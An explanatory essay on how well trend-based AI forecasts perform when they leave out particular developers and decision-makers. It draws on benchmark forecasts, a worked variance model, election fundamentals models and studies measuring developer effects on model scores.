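# How accurate are AI forecasts that leave out particular people and companies?

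## What trend-based AI forecasts predict and what they leave out

AI forecasts estimate how capable AI systems will become, when they will reach particular milestones and how quickly people will adopt them. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around them. Most are aggregate forecasts, which are based on a trend, an average of opinions or a historical frequency and do not use information about the particular people and organisations involved. How much this omission matters varies by question, and two questions from 2025 and 2026 are near the opposite extremes.

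In a survey about 2025, 421 people forecast AI performance on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing AI systems. One benchmark was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was 2% when the survey began and 24% after OpenAI's o3 model appeared. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, later reported that the result was 40.7%.

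The other question was whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would release its Grok 5 model by 30 June 2026. Traders could bet on this on Polymarket, a prediction market. Under the terms on Struct's *Grok 5 released by June 30, 2026?*, only access for the general public would count, not a closed trial. Musk had written in August 2025 that the model would be out by the end of the year. By November he was aiming for the first quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large it Could Redefine Who* (2026). In mid-June the Swedish news service Omni reported in *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* that the launch had slipped several times and that no outsider knew the date. Tesla Mag's *Grok 4.8 arrive cette semaine, annonce Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Musk announced Grok 4.8, which he said was late because xAI had rewritten much of its training software from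 scratch.

The FrontierMath question was about the best score from any developer, so if one company fell behind, another could set the record. The lead can change quickly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count four companies that released major models within 25 days in late 2025, each briefly taking the top places on benchmarks. A question about Grok 5, however, depends on xAI alone, and a forecaster can learn very little from the general trend in AI capability about whether one company's engineers will decide to rewrite their software.

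### Capability, timelines and deployment

A capability forecast estimates how well AI will perform by a given date, usually at the frontier, meaning the best performance any developer has reached. A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a given level of performance. Where a good measure exists, both can be read from the same curve of performance over time.

Many of the milestones people care about most have no agreed measure. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The wording of a milestone can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they review, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to hand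 the work over to machines, so part of the 69-year gap may reflect expectations about adoption.

Deployment forecasts concern what happens once a capability exists: whether a company releases it, who buys it, how much they use it and what changes as a result. The delays vary widely. Electricity brought productivity gains to American manufacturing two to four decades after it was first adopted, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They also note that a new capability probably exists first inside the company that developed it, and that the company may keep it there for some time for legal or strategic reasons. A forecaster can therefore be right about when a system will have a capability but badly wrong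 about when it will be released.

### How forecasters arrive at a number

Trend extrapolation means plotting past measurements against time and extending the line. A widely used measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of five hours should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert five hours. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months. Starting from five hours, that rate gives about 16 hours a year later, while a doubling time of five months would give about 26. Small differences in the fitted line therefore grow quickly. The trend also changed slightly when METR (2026) re-estimated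 the series with more tasks, though most values stayed within the earlier margins of error.

Extrapolation works for as long as the conditions behind the trend persist. It gives no warning of a breakthrough or a plateau.

Expert judgement means asking informed people for probabilities or dates and combining their answers, often by taking the median, or letting traders set a price in a prediction market. The participants may be specialists, members of the public or superforecasters, people whom researchers selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. These groups can differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for when an AI will first succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time: 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

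In a causal model, the forecaster lists what drives progress, puts a number on each driver and computes the consequences. A prominent example is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. It starts with METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon an AI would need to replace a project's whole coding staff. It then adjusts the trend for a possible slowdown in the growth of computing power and labour, which would delay that milestone, and for AI speeding up AI research, which would bring it forward. The modellers run many simulations with different values to get a range of dates. They say that only some of the values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032 after seeing the output, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

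So the methods overlap in practice. The causal model contains a trend, and forecasters use judgement to adjust its output. The methods also leave out particular companies. The AI Futures Project's model, for example, has "an AGI project" instead of a named company. This simplification is sensible for forecasting the frontier, but it seriously limits forecasts about Meta or xAI.

### Where particular people and organisations come in

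An actor-specific factor is a choice, habit, skill, incentive or other feature of one person or organisation that moves an outcome away from the aggregate prediction. Some of these factors concern the people who build AI. Meta planned about $72 billion of capital spending for 2025, most of it for AI, and a forecaster who looked only at computing power would have expected the company to keep pace. But the release of its flagship model, Behemoth, slipped to June and then to the autumn or later. Fortune (2025), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that senior executives blamed the team behind the Llama 4 models. xAI struggled to keep staff. Fortune (2026) described the company rebuilding after departures, with Musk and a colleague going back through job applications that xAI had once rejected.

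Trend-based forecasts also leave out decisions about release and regulation. Big Technology reported that Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 and then suspended access within days under pressure from the US government. The model's capabilities already existed, so even a perfect forecast of them would not have predicted the suspension.

Decisions of this sort also affect benchmark questions, because an outsider often sees only the scores that a developer chooses to publish. Some respondents to the 2025 survey expected companies to withhold good results on Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises, because high scores would invite scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is probably one reason the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Information about a particular company improves a forecast only if it is right, and these respondents had misjudged how the companies would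 behave.

The remaining factors depend on the agencies, firms and individuals who decide whether to use a product. In September 2025 xAI reached an agreement that opened the way for US federal agencies to use Grok. Few did, according to the Reuters reporting in The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story* (2026), while OpenAI and Anthropic were getting agencies to use their products under similar agreements. Grok's monthly downloads also fell, from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April. An accurate forecast of AI adoption across the whole government could still have misled anyone who applied it to Grok.

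A forecaster's age, employer or financial interests affect the prediction, whereas actor-specific factors affect the outcome being predicted. The respondents to the 2025 survey, for instance, were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that people with a stake in AI companies may try to push market prices in a direction that suits them. Better samples or incentives could reduce these problems without adding any knowledge of the laboratories. An executive who forecasts his own company's work can influence both the prediction and the outcome. Musk, for example, had an interest in the dates he predicted for Grok 5 and also the power to make them come true.

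### Base rates and the two views

A base rate is how often a type of event has happened in the past. A forecaster taking the outside view starts from a base rate, such as how often AI companies have shipped their flagship models by the date they announced. A forecaster taking the inside view reasons from the details of the case, such as whether Grok 5 has finished training. The choice of comparison group strongly affects an outside-view forecast. For Grok 5, the group could be all flagship models, which gives many cases but mostly from other companies, or dates that Musk has promised, which is closer to the question but gives fewer cases.

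*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasters' written reasons, similarly distinguishes statistical reasoning from causal reasoning, in which the forecaster names a driver and works it into the estimate. Its starting hypothesis was that a blend of the two would be associated with better accuracy, with no advantage predicted for causal reasoning alone. The AI safety centre CeSIA gives an example of combining estimates. A forecaster who gets three to four years between major breakthroughs from recent history, and one and a half to two from the growth of computing power, might settle on two to three years, with a wider range to reflect the disagreement.

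In debates about AI timelines, "inside view" usually means detail about the technology. In a review of timeline models, Epoch AI classifies Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report as an inside view. Cotra compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, and her model's median date was 2052. Her causal argument is detailed, but the forecast is still aggregate because it doesn't consider the research habits of any particular laboratory. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project prefers "gearsy" to "inside-viewy" for models with many moving parts, which avoids confusing detail about the technology with detail about particular laboratories.

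### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scorers average it over many questions, and lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

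A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Good calibration doesn't show how much a forecaster would gain from knowing the people and companies involved. Suppose three in ten promised models arrive on time. A forecaster who knows only this and answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Someone who knew the companies well enough to tell which models would arrive on time could score close to zero.

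A simple count of correct predictions is harder to interpret. The annual *State of AI Report* grades its own past forecasts, and 31 of the 59 it made from 2018 to 2024 were correct (53%). State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) argues against comparing that rate to a coin flip, because most of the predictions were of events with low base rates, so being right about half the time takes some skill.

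Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, such as predicting dates that are nearly always too late. Overconfidence means giving ranges that are narrower, or probabilities that are closer to 0 or 100%, than the forecaster's record justifies. If a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time, and the misses fall evenly on both sides, the forecaster is overconfident but not biased. Wider ranges would correct this, whereas shifting every estimate in the same direction would help only if the forecaster were biased.

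### Does the omission cause bias, overconfidence or both?

Leaving out particular actors does not necessarily bias aggregate forecasts in a consistent direction. A trend line through past records already reflects the average effect of past delays, lucky hires and cautious executives. Bias appears only if the coming year's actors differ from their predecessors in some common way, or if the forecaster applies the average to a company that is unlike the rest. The direction of the error may also vary with what is being forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in the 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

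The other part is whether aggregate forecasts are overconfident when an outcome is close, meaning that the forecast is near the question's threshold and a small shift would reverse the answer. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score after o3 was 24% and the median forecast was 40%. Predicting that the best score would pass 30% was fairly safe, because several companies would have had to stall at once for it not to. But the actual result was 40.7%, which passed 40% by less than one point, so one laboratory's decision to hold a model back from December to January could have changed the answer to a question about passing 40%. An unbiased forecaster might still have put the probability of passing 40% at 90% when something nearer to 55% was justified.

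To tell whether forecasts lean in one direction, a researcher needs many resolved forecasts and the direction of each error. Detecting overconfidence in close cases requires the probabilities forecasters stated beforehand on questions near their thresholds. Both kinds of evidence are scarce for the largest milestones. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and nobody yet has a track record at predicting AGI.

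## Why a missing factor matters most when the outcome is close

Few AI forecasts near a threshold have resolved, but a forecaster can work out from probability theory what leaving an actor out should do. Take the date on which one company reaches a milestone and treat it as a sum:

date = trend + actor term + remaining noise

The trend is the date an aggregate forecast gives. The actor term is the number of months by which the company's own habits and choices move that date, positive for a delay and negative for an earlier date. The noise covers everything else, such as a hardware fault that could have hit any company. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. On a bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the average. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of the actor term and the noise add if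 the two are independent.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trend puts the milestone at month 24 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 months. The actor term averages zero, with a standard deviation of 6 months. The total variance is 4² + 6² = 52, which gives a standard deviation of √52, or about 7.2 months. This is less than 4 + 6 because the two effects sometimes offset each other, as when a slow company has good luck or a fast one has bad luck.

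The probability that the company meets a deadline is found by subtracting 24 from the deadline, dividing by the standard deviation and looking up the result on the normal curve. For month 26, a forecaster who ignores the actor term divides 2 by 4 and gets 69%, while one who allows for it divides 2 by 7.2 and gets 61%. The last two columns of the table give the expected Brier score (lower is better), first for a forecaster who knows only how much companies vary, then for one who knows this company's actor term exactly and is uncertain only about the noise.

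| Deadline | Probability ignoring the actor term | Probability allowing for its spread | Brier score allowing for its spread | Brier score knowing the actor term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Month 26 | 69% | 61% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Month 29 | 89% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Month 36 | 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.03 |

At month 24, both methods give a 50% chance of making the deadline. The aggregate forecast is well calibrated there, since half of all such companies will make it. But knowing the company also helps most at this point, cutting the expected Brier score by about half, because the 50% averages over companies with very different chances. A company that runs six months late has a 7% chance of making the deadline, while one that runs six months early has a 93% chance.

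A forecaster who ignores the actor term is most overconfident at a moderate distance from the tie. In this example, the gap between the two probabilities peaks at 14 percentage points, about five months after the trend date. By month 36 it has shrunk to 5 points, but it may matter more there to anyone who has to plan for a late arrival, because the chance of missing the deadline is one in 21 and the forecaster put it at one in 740.

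A wider range corrects the overconfidence but recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy. At month 29, forecasting 89% instead of 76% adds about 0.02 to the expected Brier score, while not knowing the company's actor term adds more than 0.08.

Whether an aggregate forecast is overconfident depends on how the forecaster set its range. If the range is based on how far individual companies have deviated from the trend in the past, it already includes the differences between them and will be about right for a company picked at random. Part of that deviation is the developer effect, which statisticians can estimate from benchmark scores. The forecast is likely to be overconfident if the forecaster takes the narrow scatter of an industry-wide record and applies it to a single company, such as xAI or Meta.

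### When the omission also causes bias

So far the actor term has averaged zero. Suppose instead that companies of this kind run three months behind the trend. The expected date moves to month 27, and the probability of delivery by month 26 falls from 61% to 44%. A trend fitted to announced dates would need this kind of correction, but one fitted to actual delivery dates would not. For a single company with a short record, partial pooling can determine the size of the correction by shrinking the company's own record towards the average.

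A forecast that leaves out someone with a veto also tends to overestimate the chance of a release by a given date, because a chief executive or regulator can delay or stop a release but can't make the engineers finish sooner. If there is a 20% chance that someone blocks the release for good, the probability of a release by month 36 drops from 95% to 76%, and it can't rise above 80% however distant the deadline. If five people must all approve the release, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five approve is only 59%.

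The opposite happens when any one of several actors is enough, as in questions about who will be first to reach a milestone. Suppose five laboratories each expect to reach it in month 24, and their actual dates vary independently around that month with a standard deviation of 6 months. The earliest of five draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the first laboratory arrives around month 17, about seven months before the average date. The first arrival date is also less uncertain than any one laboratory's date, with a standard deviation of about 4 months.

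A forecaster who estimates when a typical laboratory will reach the milestone, and uses that date for the frontier, will therefore be about seven months too late. A trend fitted to the frontier avoids this error because each past record was set by whichever laboratory was ahead at the time, so the trend already includes the leader's head start. But a forecaster who applies the frontier trend to one of the five laboratories, without knowing which is ahead, will be about seven months too early on average.

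The frontier trend stays accurate only while the number of laboratories and the overlap between their problems stay about the same. The expected head start is seven months with five laboratories but 3.4 months with two, so if three of the five dropped out, the frontier would slip by more than three months even if the other two worked as fast as before. The head start also shrinks if the laboratories have the same problems at the same time, for example because they all depend on one chip supplier. If shared causes account for half the variance, the head start with five laboratories falls to about five months.

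### When individual differences cancel out

A forecaster can safely ignore individual actors on some questions. Suppose the forecaster is predicting the average date on which 100 firms will adopt a tool, and the firms' dates have the same standard deviation of 6 months. If the firms decide independently, the standard deviation of their average is 6/√100, or 0.6 months. Combining this with 4 months of noise gives √(4² + 0.6²), or about 4.04 months, so the differences between firms hardly matter.

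This works only if no single firm dominates. If one firm accounts for half of all use and the other 99 share the rest, the standard deviation is 3 months. The firms must also decide independently. For N equally important firms with a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of the average is:

σ²(1 − ρ)/N + σ²ρ

Only the first term shrinks as the number of firms grows. With a correlation of just 0.2, the standard deviation is 2.7 months for 100 firms and still 2.7 for a million. Managers who copy each other, buy from the same supplier or wait for the same regulator could easily produce a correlation of that size.

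*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) uses the same formula to show why the 50 American states provide far fewer than 50 independent tests of an election forecast. Whatever causes an error in one state, such as a group of voters who don't answer polls, usually causes errors in others too. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance in each of three states and needs all three. The chance of winning is 2.7% if the states are independent, but 30% if they always move together. *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018) gave Donald Trump a low chance of winning the 2016 race when it modelled the race with independent errors.

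### Election forecasts that ignore the candidates

Presidential elections are a useful test of this reasoning because the races are often close and many published forecasts ignore the candidates. These forecasts come from "fundamentals" models, which predict the vote from conditions such as economic growth and how long the president's party has held office. *Predicting elections* (Graefe, 2018) describes forecasts from the purest of these models as base-rate predictions of what would happen with generic candidates.

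A well-known example is the Time for Change model by the political scientist Alan Abramowitz. It has three inputs: the president's approval rating in the middle of the election year, economic growth in the second quarter, and whether the president's party has held the White House for more than one term. Abramowitz fitted it to the 17 elections from 1948 to 2012. In the model, each extra point of growth adds about half a percentage point to the vote share of the president's party, and seeking a third or later consecutive term lowers it by over four points. Forecasts for the 1988 to 2012 elections, each made using only data from earlier elections, were off by an average of 2.2 points.

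For 2016 the model predicted that Trump would get 51.4% of the two-party vote (votes for the Democrat or the Republican), which Abramowitz translated into a 66% chance of victory. He didn't believe the forecast because the model assumes that both parties choose mainstream candidates who can unite them and that both campaigns are equally competent, and he thought Trump broke both assumptions. He expected Trump to finish several points below the model's figure and called Hillary Clinton a strong favourite. Psychologists call the decision whether to override a model in such cases the broken-leg problem, after a model that predicts a weekly trip to the cinema for someone who has just broken a leg.

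Abramowitz was right about the popular vote. He later wrote for the Center for Politics that the model had Trump winning it by three points, whereas Clinton won it by two. But Trump won the Electoral College, the state-by-state count that decides the presidency. Knowing about the candidate had improved the forecast of the vote but led to the wrong prediction of the winner.

### How large the errors were, and which way they leaned

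Grimmer and colleagues list the average error of the published fundamentals forecasts for each of the eight elections from 1992 to 2020, with 6 to 16 models per election. The size of these errors ranges from 0.1 points in 2020 to 5.0 in 2000 and averages 2.1. Five errors are in one direction and three in the other, so the forecasts show no clear lean.

Graefe found larger errors that did lean one way. He averaged five models that use no polls on the candidates. For the elections from 2004 to 2016, they missed by 3.2 points, more than twice the error of a simple polling average, and they overestimated the Republican vote all four times. This could be a real bias, but it could also be chance, since four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight.

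The models were still useful. When Graefe averaged them with polls and expert forecasts, the error fell to 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the polls alone and 1.6 for a typical expert. The experts, mostly political scientists, could see the polls and also had actor-specific knowledge of the candidates. In 62% of their forecasts they moved away from the polls in the right direction, but they often went too far, and overall they were 7% less accurate than the polls.

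### Small errors in close races

In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) explain that the same uncertainty about vote share creates far more uncertainty about the winner when the forecast vote split is 50/50 than when it is 55/45. They argue that political polarisation may have made vote shares easier to predict, because voters stick to their parties, but winners harder to predict, because the parties are now so evenly matched that small shifts decide who wins.

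They also consider a case a moderate distance from the threshold, in which Joe Biden's forecast share is 54% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and he needs 51.7% to win the Electoral College. His chance of winning is then 87.5%. Lowering the forecast by half a point, a finer difference than any forecaster can claim to measure, reduces it to 81.6%. Leaving out a source of error also matters. If including it would raise the standard deviation from 2 points to 3.6, Biden's chance at a 54% forecast would be only 74%.

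The 2024 US presidential election was very close. Biden withdrew on 21 July, four days after the deadline for a journal's collection of forecasts, and the forecasters could redo their work with Kamala Harris as the Democratic candidate. *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* (Mongrain and Stegmaier, 2024) summarises the collection, in which the average forecast gave Harris 50.3% of the two-party vote. She received 49.19%, according to East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie’s 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*. The average was off by just over one point, about half the usual error, but it still predicted the wrong winner of the popular vote.

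A forecast of 50% can also be reasonable when the result looks decisive. Swing states tend to move together, so a near-tie in the national vote often gives one side most of them. Trump won all of them in 2024, and many people felt that the polls had misled them. But *Aiming your gatling guns in the wrong direction* (2025) points out that a two-point swing would have changed the Electoral College result, and that the leading forecasters had said a Republican sweep was plausible.

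*Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025) finds that the estimated probability of calling a state wrongly tends to be higher where the two parties are closer. Gelman and colleagues think a model deserves no more credit for naming the winner of a tied election, such as 1960 or 2000, than for guessing a coin flip. Landslides are so easy to call that they don't reveal much about a model either. They recommend judging forecasts on vote share, which provides information in every election.

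### Were the forecasters too certain?

In 2012 several election models were clearly overconfident. Linzer (2014), in *The Future of Election Forecasting*, looked at 12 models that extrapolated from past elections. Seven predicted that Barack Obama would win, and two of the others gave him only a 10% or 11% chance. Because Obama won, a 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, more than three times worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The models were built on similar theories and similar data, so their wide disagreement suggested that each was less certain than it looked.

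Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, argue that most fundamentals forecasts overstate how much we can learn from past elections. Forecasters usually treat the estimated effect of each input as exact, and ignore both the other inputs they could reasonably have chosen and the uncertainty in going from the popular vote to the Electoral College. After allowing for all this, Lauderdale and Linzer conclude that a 95% range for the national vote should extend about 7 points either side of the forecast. A range that wide includes a tie for any forecast between 43% and 57%. In 2000, seven forecasters at a conference gave Al Gore an average of 56%, according to *The 2000 U.S. Presidential Election*, so the range would have included a tie. Gore narrowly won the popular vote and lost the presidency.

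By this standard Abramowitz's 66% for Trump was about right. A range of 7 points either side corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6, which gives a forecast of 51.4% a 65% chance of winning the popular vote. So a model that leaves out the candidates can still give sensible probabilities if its author sets the range from past errors, because those errors include the effects of past candidates. Some forecasters get a similar result by pulling their forecasts towards a tie, which Linzer says helps prevent overconfidence.

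Grimmer and colleagues extend the criticism to election forecasts in general, including those based on polls. They list sources of error that forecasters leave out, such as changes over time in who answers surveys, and call the published ranges highly overoptimistic. But they also show that this is hard to prove from past results. A forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin. Gelman and colleagues similarly note that if ten independent events each have a forecast of 70%, anything from about five to nine of them happening is consistent with good calibration. The argument that forecasts are overconfident therefore rests mainly on the sources of error missing from the models, and less on a count of failed forecasts.

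### How much of the error comes from the candidates

None of these critiques attributes the overconfidence mainly to leaving out the candidates. Abramowitz suggests that poor campaigns by Michael Dukakis in 1988 and Gore in 2000 help explain why they fell short of the model's forecasts. But he made that judgement after the results were in, when it is easy to find a personal failing to explain any forecasting error.

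Surveys of voters suggest that candidates' personal qualities have a fairly small effect. Wattenberg's *The Declining Relevance of Candidate Personal Attributes in Presidential Elections* examined 60 years of interviews and found that the share of people who mentioned a candidate's personal attributes had fallen from 80% to about 60%. Their comments also followed party loyalty more closely than before and had less independent influence on how they voted. King's *Leaders' personalities and the outcomes of democratic elections* (2002) likewise argues that personal characteristics sway relatively few voters. The model's actor term is small, perhaps a point or two, but recent elections have been close enough for that to decide them.

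Aggregate forecasts can also fail for reasons unrelated to individuals. In *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025) tested forecasts based on population trends against elections since 1952. Even a forecaster who knew the future make-up of the population perfectly would have done poorly. A forecaster who attributed all such errors to the candidates would overestimate how much studying the candidates could improve forecasts.

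The results from 2024 point the same way. One of the most accurate forecasts came from a model based on the president's approval rating and each state's economy. According to ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race*, the model gave Harris a 25% chance of winning, using data from 100 days before the election. It also predicted her 226 electoral votes exactly, which must have taken some luck. In *The 2024 US Presidential Election Forecasts*, Stegmaier reports that state-level models did well as a group and contrasts them with methods that relied heavily on polls or on survey questions about a Biden–Trump rematch. Biden's withdrawal made those survey questions obsolete but didn't change the state of the economy.

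## Statistical models of AI capability and the differences between developers

Statistical models of AI capability resemble the fundamentals models of elections. They predict a score from one or two general inputs, usually a system's release date or the computing power used to train it, and most ignore which company built the system. Some researchers have checked such predictions against later results, and others have added the developer to the model to see how much of the variation in scores is associated with it.

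### How to fit a capability trend

Researchers measure the computing power used in training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For a language model, they usually estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Companies often keep both figures secret, so many forecasters use the model's release date instead, as a proxy for everything that improves over time, including larger computers and better training methods.

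A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through past scores would eventually give impossible answers. Forecasters therefore fit an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. They can go directly from date to score, or take two steps through a measure of general capability:

capability = a + b × date

score = S(c + d × capability), where S(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

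With the second approach, the forecaster can estimate each step from the most plentiful data available for it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared two capability measures. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. In earlier work, PC-1 captured about 80% of that variation.

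The first step was fitted only to frontier models and the second to all models, on the assumption that any two models with the same general capability would get about the same score. A company that trains its models for a particular benchmark would break this assumption.

### Six methods and three forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues first backtested their methods, which means fitting them to older data and checking the predictions against newer data they already had. They split 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then used the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the average error for frontier models over six benchmarks, in percentage points. The error is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

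| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate methods use only the release date as input, so they would give the same forecast for any two frontier companies that released a model on the same day. But there were few frontier models to test on, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance.

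The actual forecast, published in February 2025, used release date and Elo. It covered three benchmarks that test AI agents on practical work. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, Cybench of hacking exercises, and RE-Bench of AI research engineering problems, scored on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Result in early 2026 | Forecast error |
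|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87% | about 81% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench | 66% | about 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | about 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

On the two percentage benchmarks, the root-mean-square error was about 12 points, not much worse than the 9.5 in the backtest, even though the forecast was made almost a year ahead. The error on Cybench was slightly smaller than the 20 points by which the people in the 2025 survey fell short.

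The most serious error was on RE-Bench, because the forecast was wrong about whether AI agents had caught up with the experts. The forecast put agents below the experts in January 2026 and reaching their level around December, but they had already passed it. The 95% range for that date, August 2025 to May 2033, included the right answer, but a range of almost eight years is likely to do so and is of little use for planning.

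Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for the computing power a model uses while answering. Most of their data came from models that improved through more training, but in late 2024 OpenAI's o1 model had shown that a model could also improve by reasoning at length before it answered. Two of the three forecasts were too low, as they had warned. The SWE-Bench forecast was too high, perhaps because they assumed that a perfect score was possible. If some of the problems are faulty, that assumption would make the curve too steep near the top.

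The change that o1 brought began with a research choice at OpenAI. A trend fitted to earlier models couldn't include it, so a forecaster would have needed to know about OpenAI's research to predict it. Once other developers had adopted the method, its effect became part of the industry trend, and knowing about OpenAI in particular was less useful.

Results also depend on the software a developer puts around a model to give it tools, prompts and chances to retry. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved about 33% of the SWE-Bench problems with a simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. This gap of 29 points is larger than either of the forecast errors on the percentage benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 87% on SWE-Bench and 66% on Cybench for the best set-ups, but 54% and 55% for a simple one. So a forecast of what AI can do on a benchmark may be about right and still be far too high for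 a firm that puts little work into its tools.

### Measuring the developer effect

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much the developer matters. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. They then fitted this equation:

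ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(computing power) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the model's score after a correction for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which turns the S-curve into a straight line. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, such as published improvements in training methods. The developer effect is constant for each company, and the model effect is whatever remains unexplained.

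The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times as much computing power would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Dividing another effect by β and raising 10 to the result converts that effect into computing power. Microsoft's developer effect, for example, is 1.41, so its models scored as well as models from small developers that used about 60 times as much computing power. For DeepSeek, the multiple was only 2.3. Shared progress over the whole period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power.

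Mertens and colleagues then used a Shapley decomposition to divide the differences between models' scores among the inputs to their equation. This method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one explains.

| Source of the differences in score | All 809 models | 122 models from ten major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 32% | 45% |
| Shared progress | about 3% | about 5% |
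| Developer | about 18% | about 14% |
| Individual model | 47% | 36% |

The developer accounts for a noticeable part of the variation, but the individual model accounts for two to three times as much. When Mertens and colleagues separated the major developers' large models from their small ones, the developer's share rose to as much as 34%, partly because models within each group differ less in computing power.

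### Why the frontier is easier to predict than a company

The shares are very different for the best model of each period. Computing power explains 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last, which used about 5,000 times as much computing power as Llama 2 70B. The top score rose from 30% to 85% between the two models, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Computing power contributed +2.9 to this increase, shared progress +0.7, and the change of developer from Meta to OpenAI only +0.3. The model effect was −1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size compared with OpenAI's other models.

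The factor of 5,000 probably overstates how fast the frontier moved. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model than Llama 2, in March 2023, so the true frontier of the first period was higher. But the general result is encouraging for aggregate forecasts. If computing power drives the top score, a forecaster who can predict how much the largest training run will use doesn't need to know which company will run it.

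Computing power is a much weaker guide to the capability of a named company's models. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as a model at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times as much computing power. This gap is measured after subtracting each company's average and the effect of the release period, so even a forecaster who knows the company well would face it. If two models near the middle of the scale came from the same company and period and used equal computing power, a 41-fold gap in efficiency would mean that one scored about 35% and the other about 65%.

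Suppose a forecaster is predicting whether a company's next model will score above 50%, and knows the computing power and the developer effect exactly. If the model effects are normally distributed with that spread, a predicted score of 55% gives only about a 66% chance of passing the threshold, and a predicted score of 70% gives about a 96% chance. The result for a single model is therefore very uncertain when its predicted score is close to the threshold, even with good information about the company.

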